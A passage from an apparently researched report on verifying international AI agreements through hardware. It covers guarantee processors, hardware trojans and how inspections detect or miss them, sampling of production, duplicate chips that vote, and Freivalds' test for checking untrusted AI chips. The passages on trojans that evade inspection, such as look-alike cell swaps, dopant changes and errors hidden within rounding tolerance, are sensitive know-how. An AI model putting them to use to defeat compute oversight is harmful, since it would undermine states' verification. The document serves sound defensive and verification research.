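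The verification-only device they recommend instead avoids much of the problem because it doesn't force updates. An owner who dislikes version 13 can keep version 12, and the chip will keep working. In the example, A and B could move to version 13 on March 25 while C continued its review. C's attestations would show version 12, so A and B would know about the flaw and could ask for a physical inspection in the meantime. Nobody would need an extension or an emergency vote. In return, the states would give up the ability to block violations on the chip and would have to respond after detecting them.

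This arrangement works only if a chip running version 12 cannot produce a valid attestation for version 13. A flaw that exposed the attestation key would make such a forgery possible. Caliptra and some other roots of trust reduce the risk by calculating the key from a secret in the hardware and the firmware's hash. Each version then has a different key, and stealing the one for version 12 does not reveal the one for version 13. The secret and the circuit that uses it are in the silicon, which a firmware audit does not cover, so both sides would need some way to check the finished chip.

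## Can a finished chip be checked against its published design?

The published logic of a root of trust shows how the circuit should calculate its attestation key. A state that relies on the key also needs to know that the factory built that circuit. Turning the code into a chip takes several steps, and whoever carries out a step could change the result.

### From logic code to silicon

The netlist comes between the RTL code and the layout. It lists the standard cells the design software has picked and the connections between them. The foundry turns the finished layout into masks, patterned plates it uses to print each layer of the chip.

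| Step | Who usually controls it | How an outsider could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| RTL code to netlist | The design company, sometimes using blocks from other suppliers | Test with software whether the two are logically equivalent |
| Netlist to layout | The design company or a contractor | Extract the circuit from the layout and compare it with the netlist |
| Layout to masks to silicon | The foundry | Compare finished chips with the layout |
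| Packaging and delivery | Packaging companies and shippers | Open the package and identify the chip inside |

The first two checks compare one computer file with another, so rival states could each run them with software they trust. But the states would need the chip's layout, which the makers of all four open security chips do not publish.

Comparing files no longer helps once the layout leaves the design company. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider could intercept the file or break into the foundry's storage. An employee with access to the files could also change the layout without help, and normal production would then copy the change into every chip.

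### What a hardware trojan does

A hardware trojan has a payload, the harm it does, and often a trigger, the condition that activates it. The payload might shut the chip down, leak a key, make random numbers predictable, wear the chip out early, or give an ordinary program the powers of the operating system. In a guarantee processor, a cheating owner would most want a payload that signs false statements, while a hostile manufacturer might prefer a leak or a kill switch.

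Trojans also differ in the physical change they need. An attacker can add cells in the gaps between existing ones, replace a cell with another of the same size, or change the material of a transistor without changing its shape. Researchers have had to invent their own examples. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) described one in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* and noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice.

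### Checks that leave the chip working

Functional testing feeds a chip inputs and compares its outputs with the outputs expected from the design. It doesn't damage the chip, so a manufacturer can test every one. It finds trojans that are always active, but it will probably miss a trojan triggered by an unlikely sequence of events, because testers are unlikely to produce that sequence, just as they could not find a secret 128-bit command by guessing.

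Electrical fingerprinting also leaves the chip intact. The inspector measures the chip's power use, temperature or the time signals take to cross it, and looks for differences from a chip known to be clean. The inspector could get this reference by measuring a few chips and then taking them apart to confirm that they match the layout. But chips of the same design always vary slightly, and a very small trojan can hide within that variation. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes fingerprinting as effective mainly against large trojans in simple circuits.

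They also point out that a more elaborate trigger is harder to set off by accident during testing but usually needs more circuitry, which makes the trojan easier to see. This is why inspectors want to look inside the chip as well as test it.

Inspectors usually remove material from the chip until the layer of interest is exposed, then photograph that layer with a scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons to show details far too small to see with visible light. This destroys the chip, so they can inspect only a sample and must infer from it what the other chips contain.

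### The Bochum experiment

The most detailed public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Bochum, at the Belgian university UCLouvain and at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. They used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer processes. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with smaller features.

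The researchers could not add trojans to existing chips. Instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains, Moos altered the design files so that they no longer quite matched the chips. For each chip, this "red team" made ten changes at random positions. In four places, the file now showed only filler where the chip had a working cell, as if someone had added a cell to the chip. In the other six, the file showed a different working cell from the one in the chip. The "blue team" then had to find the changes.

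The blue team milled away most of the silicon from the back of each chip, etched off the rest with a chemical, and photographed the exposed bottom layer, which holds the cells. The picture of the 65-nanometer chip is made up of 4,225 images. Software stitched the images together, lined them up with the design file, and cropped out each cell. It checked for contacts where there should have been filler, and compared each working cell with another that had the same label.

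| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, including filler | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computer analysis | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

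The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to sort through by hand. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28-nanometer chip a single hair could hide a whole row.

The analysis ran on ordinary computers, but the imaging needed a laboratory. Steffen Becker, who co-wrote the study, told the trade fair COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars, and that the procedure was so expensive that it was worthwhile only if there was already a concrete suspicion. Rival states would already have such a suspicion, so the expense could be worthwhile for them.

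The results are encouraging for a treaty partly because the method needs little from the foundry. The software uses each cell's position, size and label, and determines what a normal cell looks like from the chip itself. A designer could therefore publish enough for this check without releasing the foundry's confidential cell drawings. But if somebody altered every cell of one type in the same way, the cells would all match each other and the software would not detect the change. To catch that, inspectors would have to see the foundry's drawings.

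The images also show only the bottom layer, so an attacker who left every cell alone and rerouted a wire above them would go undetected. Checking the wires means removing and photographing the metal layers one at a time, then tracing the connections. *Towards Unsupervised SEM Image Segmentation for IC Layout Extraction* (Paar, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to automate part of this work without people labeling examples first. On 648 images of the two lowest wiring layers of a commercial chip, the method's error rate was well below 1%. That is good for image processing, but if software misread even 0.1% of a million connections, people would have to check a thousand places.

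### Cells that look alike

The three misses on the 28 nanometer chip could have occurred because the microscope was not good enough or because some cells really do look the same. Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the original study, re-examined the images to find out.

Their method reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. To remove noise, it lines up 50 examples of each type of cell and keeps only the dots that appear in most of them. The similarity score of two types is the share of their dots that match, so identical patterns score 1. In one pair of OR gates, 12 of their combined 16 dots match, which gives a score of 0.75.

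On the original test, the new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. It raised 30 false alarms on the 90 nanometer chip, 16 on the 40 nanometer chip and 91 on the 28 nanometer chip. On the 65 nanometer chip it raised more than 5,000 because it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The older method works better for that chip. The analysis ran on a laptop and took about a day for the 28 nanometer chip, plus a few hours of manual review.

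However, the red team chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. At 28 nanometers, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cell types with different functions and identical dot patterns. The 90 and 40 nanometer chips had one such pair each, and the closest pair at 65 nanometers scored 0.97. Most of the pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which swaps 0 and 1. By the researchers' counts, about 9,600 cells on the 28 nanometer chip are of a type that looks identical to another type.

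To see how much harm this could do, they designed a small open-source processor in two of these processes and swapped a few cells for their opposites. Two swaps at 28 nanometers, or three at 65, were enough to make the processor treat every program as fully trusted. They did not manufacture either version. A trojan this simple is always active, so a test that tried a forbidden operation would expose it. Adding a trigger would take more swaps and much more skill.

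Dorschel and colleagues conclude that better microscopes alone won't solve the problem, and they expect it to get worse in newer processes, though that prediction rests on a single 28 nanometer library. Their remedy is to have the design software avoid the nine cell types involved. When they did this, the 28 nanometer processor grew by 0.013% and its timing and power use changed by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. A team designing a guarantee processor from scratch could easily adopt this rule, but it can't help chips already on sale.

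### Changes that leave the layout intact

A transistor works because the manufacturer adds traces of other elements, called dopants, to particular regions of the silicon. In 2013, Becker and colleagues proposed a trojan that changes only the dopants. It needs no extra cells or wires, so every wiring layer looks legitimate. They applied it to part of a random-number generator based on an Intel design and to an encryption circuit with defences against side-channel analysis. They argued that even fine-grained optical inspection would not reveal the change.

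A Japanese team, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, disagreed the next year in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They removed the layers of a chip down to the contacts that touch the transistors and photographed it with an electron microscope. The contacts looked brighter or darker depending on the dopants beneath them, an effect engineers already used to find manufacturing faults. The team could distinguish all four combinations of dopants. The chip was not one of the 2013 trojans, but it used the same principle to hide its design from competitors.

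The reply shows that dopant changes can be seen, but finding them is still expensive. Sugawara and colleagues calculated that photographing the contact layer could take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. Twelve years later, Dorschel and colleagues still expected good dopant images of a whole chip to be costly and difficult. The technique is improving, and *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), a conference paper from October, describes a system intended to prevent air from contaminating a sample on its way to the microscope. Inspectors could also save time by using the method only on the most sensitive circuits, such as the random-number generator and the key storage.

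Another weakness of dopant trojans, Yang and colleagues note, is that they can only alter existing circuits, which makes an elaborate trigger difficult to build and gives functional testing a better chance of finding the trojans.

In 2016, Yang's own team took nearly the opposite approach, with a trojan that can be as small as one added gate. It uses the circuit's analog behavior (gradual changes in voltage), so simulations of the digital logic miss it. The team manufactured a processor containing the trojan. An ordinary program written to trigger it could take full control of the chip, but a varied set of normal programs never set it off. The researchers also expected it to escape the electrical checks known at the time.

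But the added gate takes up room, and its designers put it in empty space on the chip. The Bochum team found all 16 of its added cells, even at 28 nanometers, so a careful comparison with the layout should also reveal a gate like this. The team did not test the method on an analog trojan, and it would work only if the inspector photographed a chip that contained one.

### X-rays

If an inspection left the chip intact, people could use the same chip they had checked. The most promising method for this is X-ray ptychography. A narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, a detector records the patterns of scattered X-rays, and a computer reconstructs the structure from them. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional map of the transistors and wires.

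Until recently the method could only resolve details down to about 15 nanometers, too coarse for the smallest transistors. In 2024, Tomas Aidukas and colleagues resolved details of 4 nanometers on a commercial chip made with a 7 nanometer process. EPFL's *X-ray world record* reports that they used the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays). According to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, collecting the data took 40 hours, and a brighter beam could in theory reduce that to one hour.

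The team recorded about 14,000 resolution elements a second, or two billion in 40 hours. If each element is a cube 4 nanometers wide, the scan covered only about 130 cubic micrometers, equal to a cube 5 micrometers wide. Scanning one square millimeter of chip to that depth would take 40,000 such scans, or about 180 years. If each scan took one hour, it would take four and a half years.

Inspection would be much faster for a chip made with an older manufacturing process, because the inspector would not need such fine detail. At a resolution of 20 nanometers, each element has 125 times the volume, so at the same number of elements per second, a square millimeter would take about a year and a half with the 2024 equipment and two weeks with the brighter beam. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025) emphasize that X-rays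 can image intact chips, but acknowledge that electron microscopes still achieve higher resolution. For now, an inspector could use X-rays to examine a suspicious spot on a chip but not to search the whole chip.

### How long would a guarantee processor take?

The Bochum figures give a rough idea of how much work Petrie and Aarne's proposed scans would take. Imaging the 28 nanometer chip took 36 hours for 0.96 square millimeters, or about 37 hours per square millimeter.

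A Blackwell GPU consists of two pieces of silicon of roughly 800 square millimeters each. A guarantee processor with 1/192 of the GPU's computing power would cover about 8 square millimeters if area scales with computing power and both are made with the same advanced process. EPFL puts the density of such processes at more than 100 million transistors per square millimeter, probably about ten times that of the 28 nanometer chip, so a guarantee processor made at 28 nanometers might need 80 square millimeters.

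| Chip | Area | Imaging with one microscope | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor, advanced process | 8 mm² | 13 days | 800 |
| Guarantee processor, 28 nm | 80 mm² | 4 months | 8,000 |
| Whole Blackwell GPU | 1,600 mm² | Nearly 7 years | 150,000 |

The estimate of false alarms is based on the rate that Dorschel and colleagues achieved at 28 nanometers. All the figures cover only the cell layer. Checking the wiring would increase them, and checking all the dopants might make them several times larger.

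The two rows for the advanced process are also optimistic, because smaller features need more detailed images. A microscope with many electron beams can already resolve the lowest metal layer of a 10 nanometer chip, as an article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025) shows. But the stitched image covers about 64 by 50 micrometers, and covering even the smaller guarantee processor would take 2,600 such images. The smallest process in the Bochum experiment, which tested detection on whole blocks of logic, was 28 nanometers, several generations behind the processes used for AI chips.

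The designers therefore have to choose between a compact chip that is hard to inspect and a larger one, made with an older process, that inspectors already know how to read. The older process looks safer. Four months of imaging is tolerable for a design that might stay in production for years, and four microscopes could finish in one month. The designers could also shorten the imaging by giving up some computing power. A chip of 2 square millimeters that only stored keys, checked updates and signed receipts would take about three days to image.

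Petrie and Aarne also mention simplifying inspection by running some of the checking logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA consists largely of the same few blocks repeated many times, so an irregularity might be easier to spot. The manufacturer also does not know in advance what each block will do.

A government could scan a whole GPU. Twenty microscopes could photograph the cells of a Blackwell in about four months if they matched the speed achieved at Bochum. Inspectors would need Nvidia's layout to compare with the images. Without it, they could compare one Blackwell with another, but that would not reveal a change the foundry had made to every chip.

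## How much do overseen production and duplicate chips add?

Fully inspecting a chip destroys it, so no chip a data center uses has been fully inspected. To give states a reason to trust those chips, Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals oversee production together and examine a random sample of the finished devices. They also suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, so that nobody has to rely on one maker.

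### From the factory to the data center

An international body, inspectors from each major state, or both could oversee production. The main safeguards apply at different points between the foundry and the customer.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines at the foundry make only the approved design unless an overseer authorizes another | Using a different set of masks | A change to the machines' settings, such as the dose of dopants |
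| Somebody other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor | Shipping chips that misbehave in ordinary use | A trojan that waits for a secret trigger |
| Chips go to testing facilities at random | Steering bad chips to a corrupt tester | A trojan that an honest tester would also miss |
| Cameras and an observer from each major bloc watch the facilities | Swapping or diverting chips by hand | A change inside a machine or a computer file |
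| Chips travel in tamper-evident packaging | Swapping them on the way | A change from before they were packed |
| Inspectors run destructive checks on about one finished device in a thousand | Producing bad chips in bulk | A few bad chips, or a change that inspection misses |

Customers would also receive their devices at random, so a state that had corrupted one batch could not make sure it bought that batch. Security researchers could request random devices to attack. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole procedure, because the main suspects are the participating states, which would know it anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds employee interviews and checks for unauthorized production.

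Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to get past several largely independent layers of security. The attacker would need to tamper with several machines unnoticed, put the backdoor in particular batches, rig the routing so that those batches reached a corrupt testing facility, and then escape the final sample. They think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips.

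A well-designed trojan, though, removes one of those obstacles. A chip with a secret trigger will pass an honest test as easily as a rigged one, so its maker doesn't need to tamper with the routing. The remaining obstacles are the overseers at the foundry and the final inspection. An observer in a factory can see people moving trays of chips but not what happens inside a machine. The proposed background checks on staff, which would look for links to intelligence agencies, may also depend on records held by the state that hosts the factory, which may itself be the suspect.

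Aarne and Petrie claim only that production would probably not be the weakest link, because attackers could compromise the devices more easily in other ways. This seems right for an owner, who has the devices in its own building. But a state that wants to spy on or sabotage a rival's data center can't easily get at the devices there, so the factory may be its best opportunity.

### What a sample of one in a thousand catches

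Suppose inspectors pick each device with probability p, and n devices are compromised. Each compromised device escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the inspectors pick at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.001, the chance that inspectors sample at least one compromised device is about 10% if there are 100 such devices, 63% if there are 1,000 and 95% if there are 3,000. Aarne and Petrie give the 63% figure, but in a footnote they mislabel the formula as the chance that inspectors sample none of the compromised devices, which is 37% for 1,000 devices.

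The inspectors also have to recognize the change when they see it. If they do so with probability d, each compromised device has a p × d chance of exposing the attacker, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

| Chance of recognizing the change (d) | 100 compromised | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
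| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table may overstate how well inspection works, because it treats each device as an independent chance to spot the change. That is reasonable if inspectors miss a trojan because of dust on one image, but not if their method can't detect that kind of trojan on any chip, as when the trojan is a rerouted wire and they photograph only the cells. If there is a 10% chance that the method can detect the trojan, the chance of finding it can't exceed 10%, even with 10,000 compromised devices and a much larger sample. Adding a different kind of inspection would then help more than repeating the same one.

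States could estimate d by planting altered chips and counting how many the inspectors find. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar test, in which authorized groups, including intelligence agencies, try to compromise production and earn a reward if they succeed. The estimate would cover only the methods those groups were willing to reveal, and an agency might keep its best method for later use.

Imaging is also slow. A production run of a million devices would give a sample of 1,000. At the speed of the Bochum experiment, one microscope would need about four months to image each 28 nanometer guarantee processor, so imaging the whole sample in a year would take about 340 microscopes. Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to image only some of the sampled chips. Imaging one in ten would take 34 microscopes, but if an attacker had compromised 1,000 chips in the run, inspectors would have only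 a 10% chance of imaging at least one of them. That chance would reach 95% only if about 30,000 chips were compromised.

The rest of the sample would still go through cheaper tests. Inspectors would check that tampering disables the device, and they would fuzz it by feeding it random inputs and looking for unexpected behavior. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried a version of fuzzing on a radiation detector of the kind inspectors might use on nuclear warheads. They recorded how the clean instrument responded to a random series of settings, then repeated the series after a simulated attack.

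In one attack, malicious code duplicated 10% of the detector's readings, but only during the hour of the planned inspection, so that a warhead missing a tenth of its radioactive material would look complete. The random settings included the system's clock, so the test could run the instrument as if it were that hour. The method detected both kinds of tampering the team tried. It can find triggers that testers think of varying, like the date, but not a long secret number.

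Sampling works best against a change to the masks, because the change appears in every chip made from them and one good inspection can reveal it. A saboteur who wanted to alter only a few chips would need a second set of masks or a way to swap chips later. Locked machines, cameras and sealed packaging are meant to make both difficult, so they make the sample more useful even though none of them can detect a trojan.

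### Why one bad chip may be enough

A state hiding a large training run would need thousands of compromised devices, so if imaging can detect the change, inspecting a sample would almost certainly expose at least one. Even a 40% chance of exposure might deter a covert adversary if the other states would retaliate.

Breaking rules about fine-tuning or deployment might take only a few compromised chips, and stealing a powerful model might take just one. If only one chip is bad, the chance of sampling it is 0.1%. Inspectors would have to destroy half of all the devices produced to have an even chance of finding it.

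Random delivery doesn't prevent spying through compromised devices. Suppose ten devices in a million are compromised. A state that buys a tenth of the million will receive one compromised device on average, too few to hide a large training run. But if a spy compromised the devices and the target buys 30% of the million, about three will end up in the target's data centers, and any of the ten would serve the spy's purpose. The spy would still need a way to get the stolen model out of the data center.

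### How arms inspectors use random selection

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with their instruments. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* to New START, a US–Russian treaty that has since expired, let inspectors bring one to three sets of neutron detectors to each point of entry. The host had up to eight hours to examine them and could take them partly apart without damaging them. The sets then stayed in sealed containers until inspectors chose one. Before first using a detector model, the inspecting side also had to give the host one example to buy or examine. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an earlier agreement under the START treaty, allowed five days for the examination.

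These detectors only had to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as the host claimed. Measuring a warhead would be harder, because the instrument would pick up classified information, so the host would not let the instrument leave afterwards. The inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it, and each side would want to be the last to examine it in private.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes a way around this. The two sides develop the instrument together, and the host checks several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home and dissect.

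Suppose the host has rigged five of ten copies. The chance that inspectors use a rigged copy and take a good one home is 5/10 × 5/9, or 28%. The chance that they take a rigged one home is 50%, so the host is more likely to be caught than to succeed. If it rigs only one copy, both chances are 10%.

Inspectors face much worse odds with AI chips than with instruments for warhead inspections. In a warhead inspection, a rigged copy does harm only if it is picked for use, so one rigged instrument in ten has a 10% chance of doing harm. In a data center, every chip that inspectors do not destroy goes into use. If they destroy 0.1% of a million chips at random, a single rigged chip has a 99.9% chance of entering service.

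Warhead inspectors can also repeat the draw, whereas a guarantee processor goes into its device only once. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes a scheme in which the host loads detectors in advance with the "negative" of the neutron pattern it expects. Just before the test, the inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use on a reference warhead and which to use on the warhead under inspection. If the host had doctored one set to hide a fake, there would be a 50% chance that the inspector would use it on the wrong warhead. After ten independent tests, the host's chance of success would be below one in a thousand.

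The comparison also fails on time and complexity. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection is not authentication in itself, and that it depends on knowing that neither copy has changed since the draw. That is hard to establish for an instrument stored in the host's country between inspections, and harder still for an AI chip that might spend years in its owner's building.

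In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) chose an old processor for their inspection device because earlier teams had struggled to show that modern electronics contained no hidden switches. The old processor has about 4,200 transistors, while a 28 nanometer guarantee processor of 80 square millimeters might have around 800 million.

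Arms control doesn't have a long record of success to borrow from either. Vavrek and colleagues note that New START's equipment checks were mostly basic tests that the detectors responded to neutrons, and they call authentication "an open problem". A more recent paper, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), describes a design that uses separate analog parts, which are easier to inspect than a chip, but it does not settle how much destructive testing the design would need.

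### Whose design should the factory make?

Overseers can make sure a factory follows a design, but this helps only if the states trust the design. The quickest option is to review an existing design, and Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on current technology. But the security parts of commercial chips are often closely tied to the maker's other proprietary systems, so governments could not easily require other companies to copy those parts alone. A very suspicious state might also reject any design that its own engineers had not helped create.

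The second option is for the states to design the device together. Britain and Norway did this on a small scale with an instrument for nuclear inspections. It shows a green light if it detects fissile material and a red light if it doesn't, and reveals nothing else. According to the UK government (2012), each country built a prototype from the agreed design in 2009, and a second joint system followed in 2010. Hoibraten (2011) describes the aim as the simplest possible solution, using cheap commercial components. The precedent is encouraging, but the partners were allies and the instrument was far simpler than a guarantee processor.

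MacArthur and colleagues add that either side should be able to veto a joint design, and that neither should be allowed to include a "black box", a part the other side does not fully understand. Chip designers would find the black box rule hard to follow. Even today's open security chips contain closed parts, and a joint team would have to replace them or persuade their owners to disclose them.

As a third option, each bloc could supply its own version of the same part. Aarne and Petrie think this would work best with only two blocs, whose members trust each other. The duplicate parts might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the total, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable.

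In a variation, each bloc would build the enclosures for the other's AI chips. Both would then want to make the enclosures as strong as possible, and a bloc that hid a weakness in the enclosures it built would have trouble reaching the other's chips to exploit it. The same arrangement would not work for guarantee processors, because a flaw in the licensing system could let one bloc restrict the other's chips remotely.

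### Two chips that must agree, or three that vote

Suppose each bloc supplies one guarantee processor, both run the same checks, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. Neither bloc can falsify a receipt alone, because the other's chip would produce a different output. But either bloc can halt the device by making its own chip produce a wrong output. If a secret signal could trigger this in every device at once, each bloc would have a kill switch for the other's data centers. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several makers may increase the risk of sabotage by a single bad chip.

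They also suggest having three processors vote. They write this as "¾ voting", but with three chips they must mean two out of three. A single bad chip is then outvoted and can neither falsify a receipt nor halt the device, though two bad chips working together can do both.

As with signatures on a firmware update, the number of bad chips an attacker needs depends on how many must agree.

| Arrangement | Bad chips needed to falsify an output | Bad chips needed to halt the device |
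|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1 |
| Two chips, both must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three chips, two must agree | 2 | 2 |
| Three chips, all must agree | 3 | 1 |
| Five chips, three must agree | 3 | 3 |

Voting also makes a device less likely to halt because of ordinary breakdowns. If each chip independently has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a device that needs two chips to agree has about a 2% chance of halting that year, compared with about 0.03% for one that uses two-out-of-three voting.

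The political difficulty is deciding who makes the third chip. If either bloc makes it, that bloc controls two of the three votes. The blocs would need another supplier that each trusted not to side with the other. If they couldn't find one, they would have to choose between a device that either bloc can halt and a device that one of them controls.

Duplication works well with random assembly. Suppose a spy compromises 1,000 of the million chips made at each bloc's factory. If the assemblers pair the chips at random, only about one of the million devices will contain two bad chips. A random sample of 1,000 devices would also have about an 86% chance of including at least one of the roughly 2,000 devices with a bad chip.

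None of this helps if both chips have the same flaw. If they run the same firmware, a bug in it will make both give the same wrong answer. Each bloc could write its own firmware from a shared specification, but then a harmless difference between the two versions might halt the device. A compromised chip can also leak secrets without winning a vote, and every extra processor is another chip with access to the data.

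Even honest chips would not always match. Two chips generating a session key, for example, would produce different random numbers. To solve this, the chips could exchange hashes of their numbers, then reveal the numbers and add them. Neither chip could change its number after seeing the other's, so the total would be unpredictable as long as one chip was honest. Each chip would also sign with its own private key, so an inspector would have to check two signatures on every statement. Aarne and Petrie leave the engineering details of such a system to others.

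Something also has to compare the outputs and block the device when they differ. An attacker who could rewire that part would not need to compromise either processor. Aarne and Petrie would therefore protect it with an enclosure that both blocs trust, or with nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. If the enclosures also surrounded the AI chip, every layer would have to let the chip's heat out. But the comparison is simple, and a circuit that checks whether two streams of bits match can be far smaller than the processors producing them.

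## Can simple hardware check a chip that nobody trusts?

With overseen production and duplicate suppliers, rival states might both be able to trust a guarantee processor. But the AI chip beside it would still have a secret design, and imaging a single Blackwell GPU would take one microscope nearly seven years. The flexHEG plan therefore treats the AI chip as untrusted and uses the guarantee processor to check its answers. This can work because checking an answer often takes much less computation than producing it.

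### Recomputing a random share

Under Petrie and Aarne's black-box approach, the guarantee processor recomputes a randomly chosen part of each result. With 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, it could redo the work of one of the chip's 192 computing units, called streaming multiprocessors.

Suppose the guarantee processor checks each result with probability 1/192, and the AI chip cannot predict which results it will check. By the formula for sampling finished devices, the processor has an even chance of catching at least one false result after the chip has produced 133 of them, and a 95% chance after about 575. Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip performs roughly ten large operations a second, so if every result were false, the processor would probably detect one within a minute.

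That is enough to catch an owner who claims to be serving customers while training a model, because nearly all the reported results would be false. It is much weaker against sabotage, because a trojan that corrupts one result at a critical moment has a 99.5% chance of escaping detection.

### Freivalds' test

Matrix multiplication has a much better check. This matters because many basic neural network operations can be written as matrix multiplications, as *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) points out.

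A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, but multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers, called a vector, takes only n². The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds used this difference in a test he published in the 1970s:

1. The AI chip returns a matrix C and claims that it equals AB.
2. The checker picks a vector r made of random zeros and ones.
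3. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and separately computes Cr.
4. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns C, which has 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), so the checker finds the error. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the checker misses it. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

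One round misses a wrong matrix with probability at most one half. Suppose a row of C contains an error, and the checker has chosen every entry of r except the one that multiplies that error. Changing this last entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Each further round with a new vector halves the bound again.

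Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 2 trillion operations, counting additions. One round of checking takes three matrix–vector products, or about 600 million operations, about 1/3,300 as many.

| Check on a 10,000 × 10,000 product | Share of the original work | Chance of catching a single wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute 1/192 of the entries | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One round of Freivalds' test | 0.03% | At least 50% |
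| 17 rounds | 0.5% | At least 99.999% |
| 20 rounds | 0.6% | At least 99.9999% |

With exact arithmetic, a single round can be enough. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) proves that if the checker draws the entries of r from the whole numbers below a large prime p and does all its arithmetic modulo p, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/p. The proof depends on the chip fixing its answer before the checker draws r. If the chip could read r in advance and r was (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column without being caught. The design also ties A and B to earlier records, because otherwise a chip could pass by correctly multiplying the wrong matrices.

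For the checker, reading the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. The test has to read all three matrices, which hold 300 million numbers in total, and an H100 at its fastest could finish the multiplication in about a millisecond. Even at one byte per number, the checker would have to read 300 gigabytes a second to keep up, three times what a fast network card can carry. It would therefore have to test a random selection of products, and it would miss any false result in a product it skipped.

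The test also saves no computation when the AI chip is only multiplying a matrix by a vector, as *Maverick* (2026) notes. This happens when a language model writes for one user at a time. *Slalom* (2018), a system in which a small protected processor checks neural-network layers computed on an untrusted one, has two remedies. The first is for the operator to process many inputs together as a batch, so that they form a matrix. The second relies on a finished model's weights staying fixed, which lets the checker do part of the test in advance with a secret vector and reuse the result. Using the same secret for n checks raises the chance of missing an error by at most a factor of n. During training the weights change at every step, so the checker would have to rely on batches.

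### The trouble with rounding

AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep only a few significant digits, so the order of additions can change the answer. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. But if the chip adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A chip that computes correctly could therefore fail a test that requires exact equality.

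The test can allow for rounding by accepting small differences, but false results within that tolerance can also pass. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) adapts the test to ordinary decimal numbers by drawing the entries of r from a bell curve. It concludes that the chance of detection depends on the size of the error and the precision of the arithmetic. The figures in the table therefore hold only for errors clearly larger than the rounding. A trojan could shift millions of results by less than the tolerance and still pass every check.

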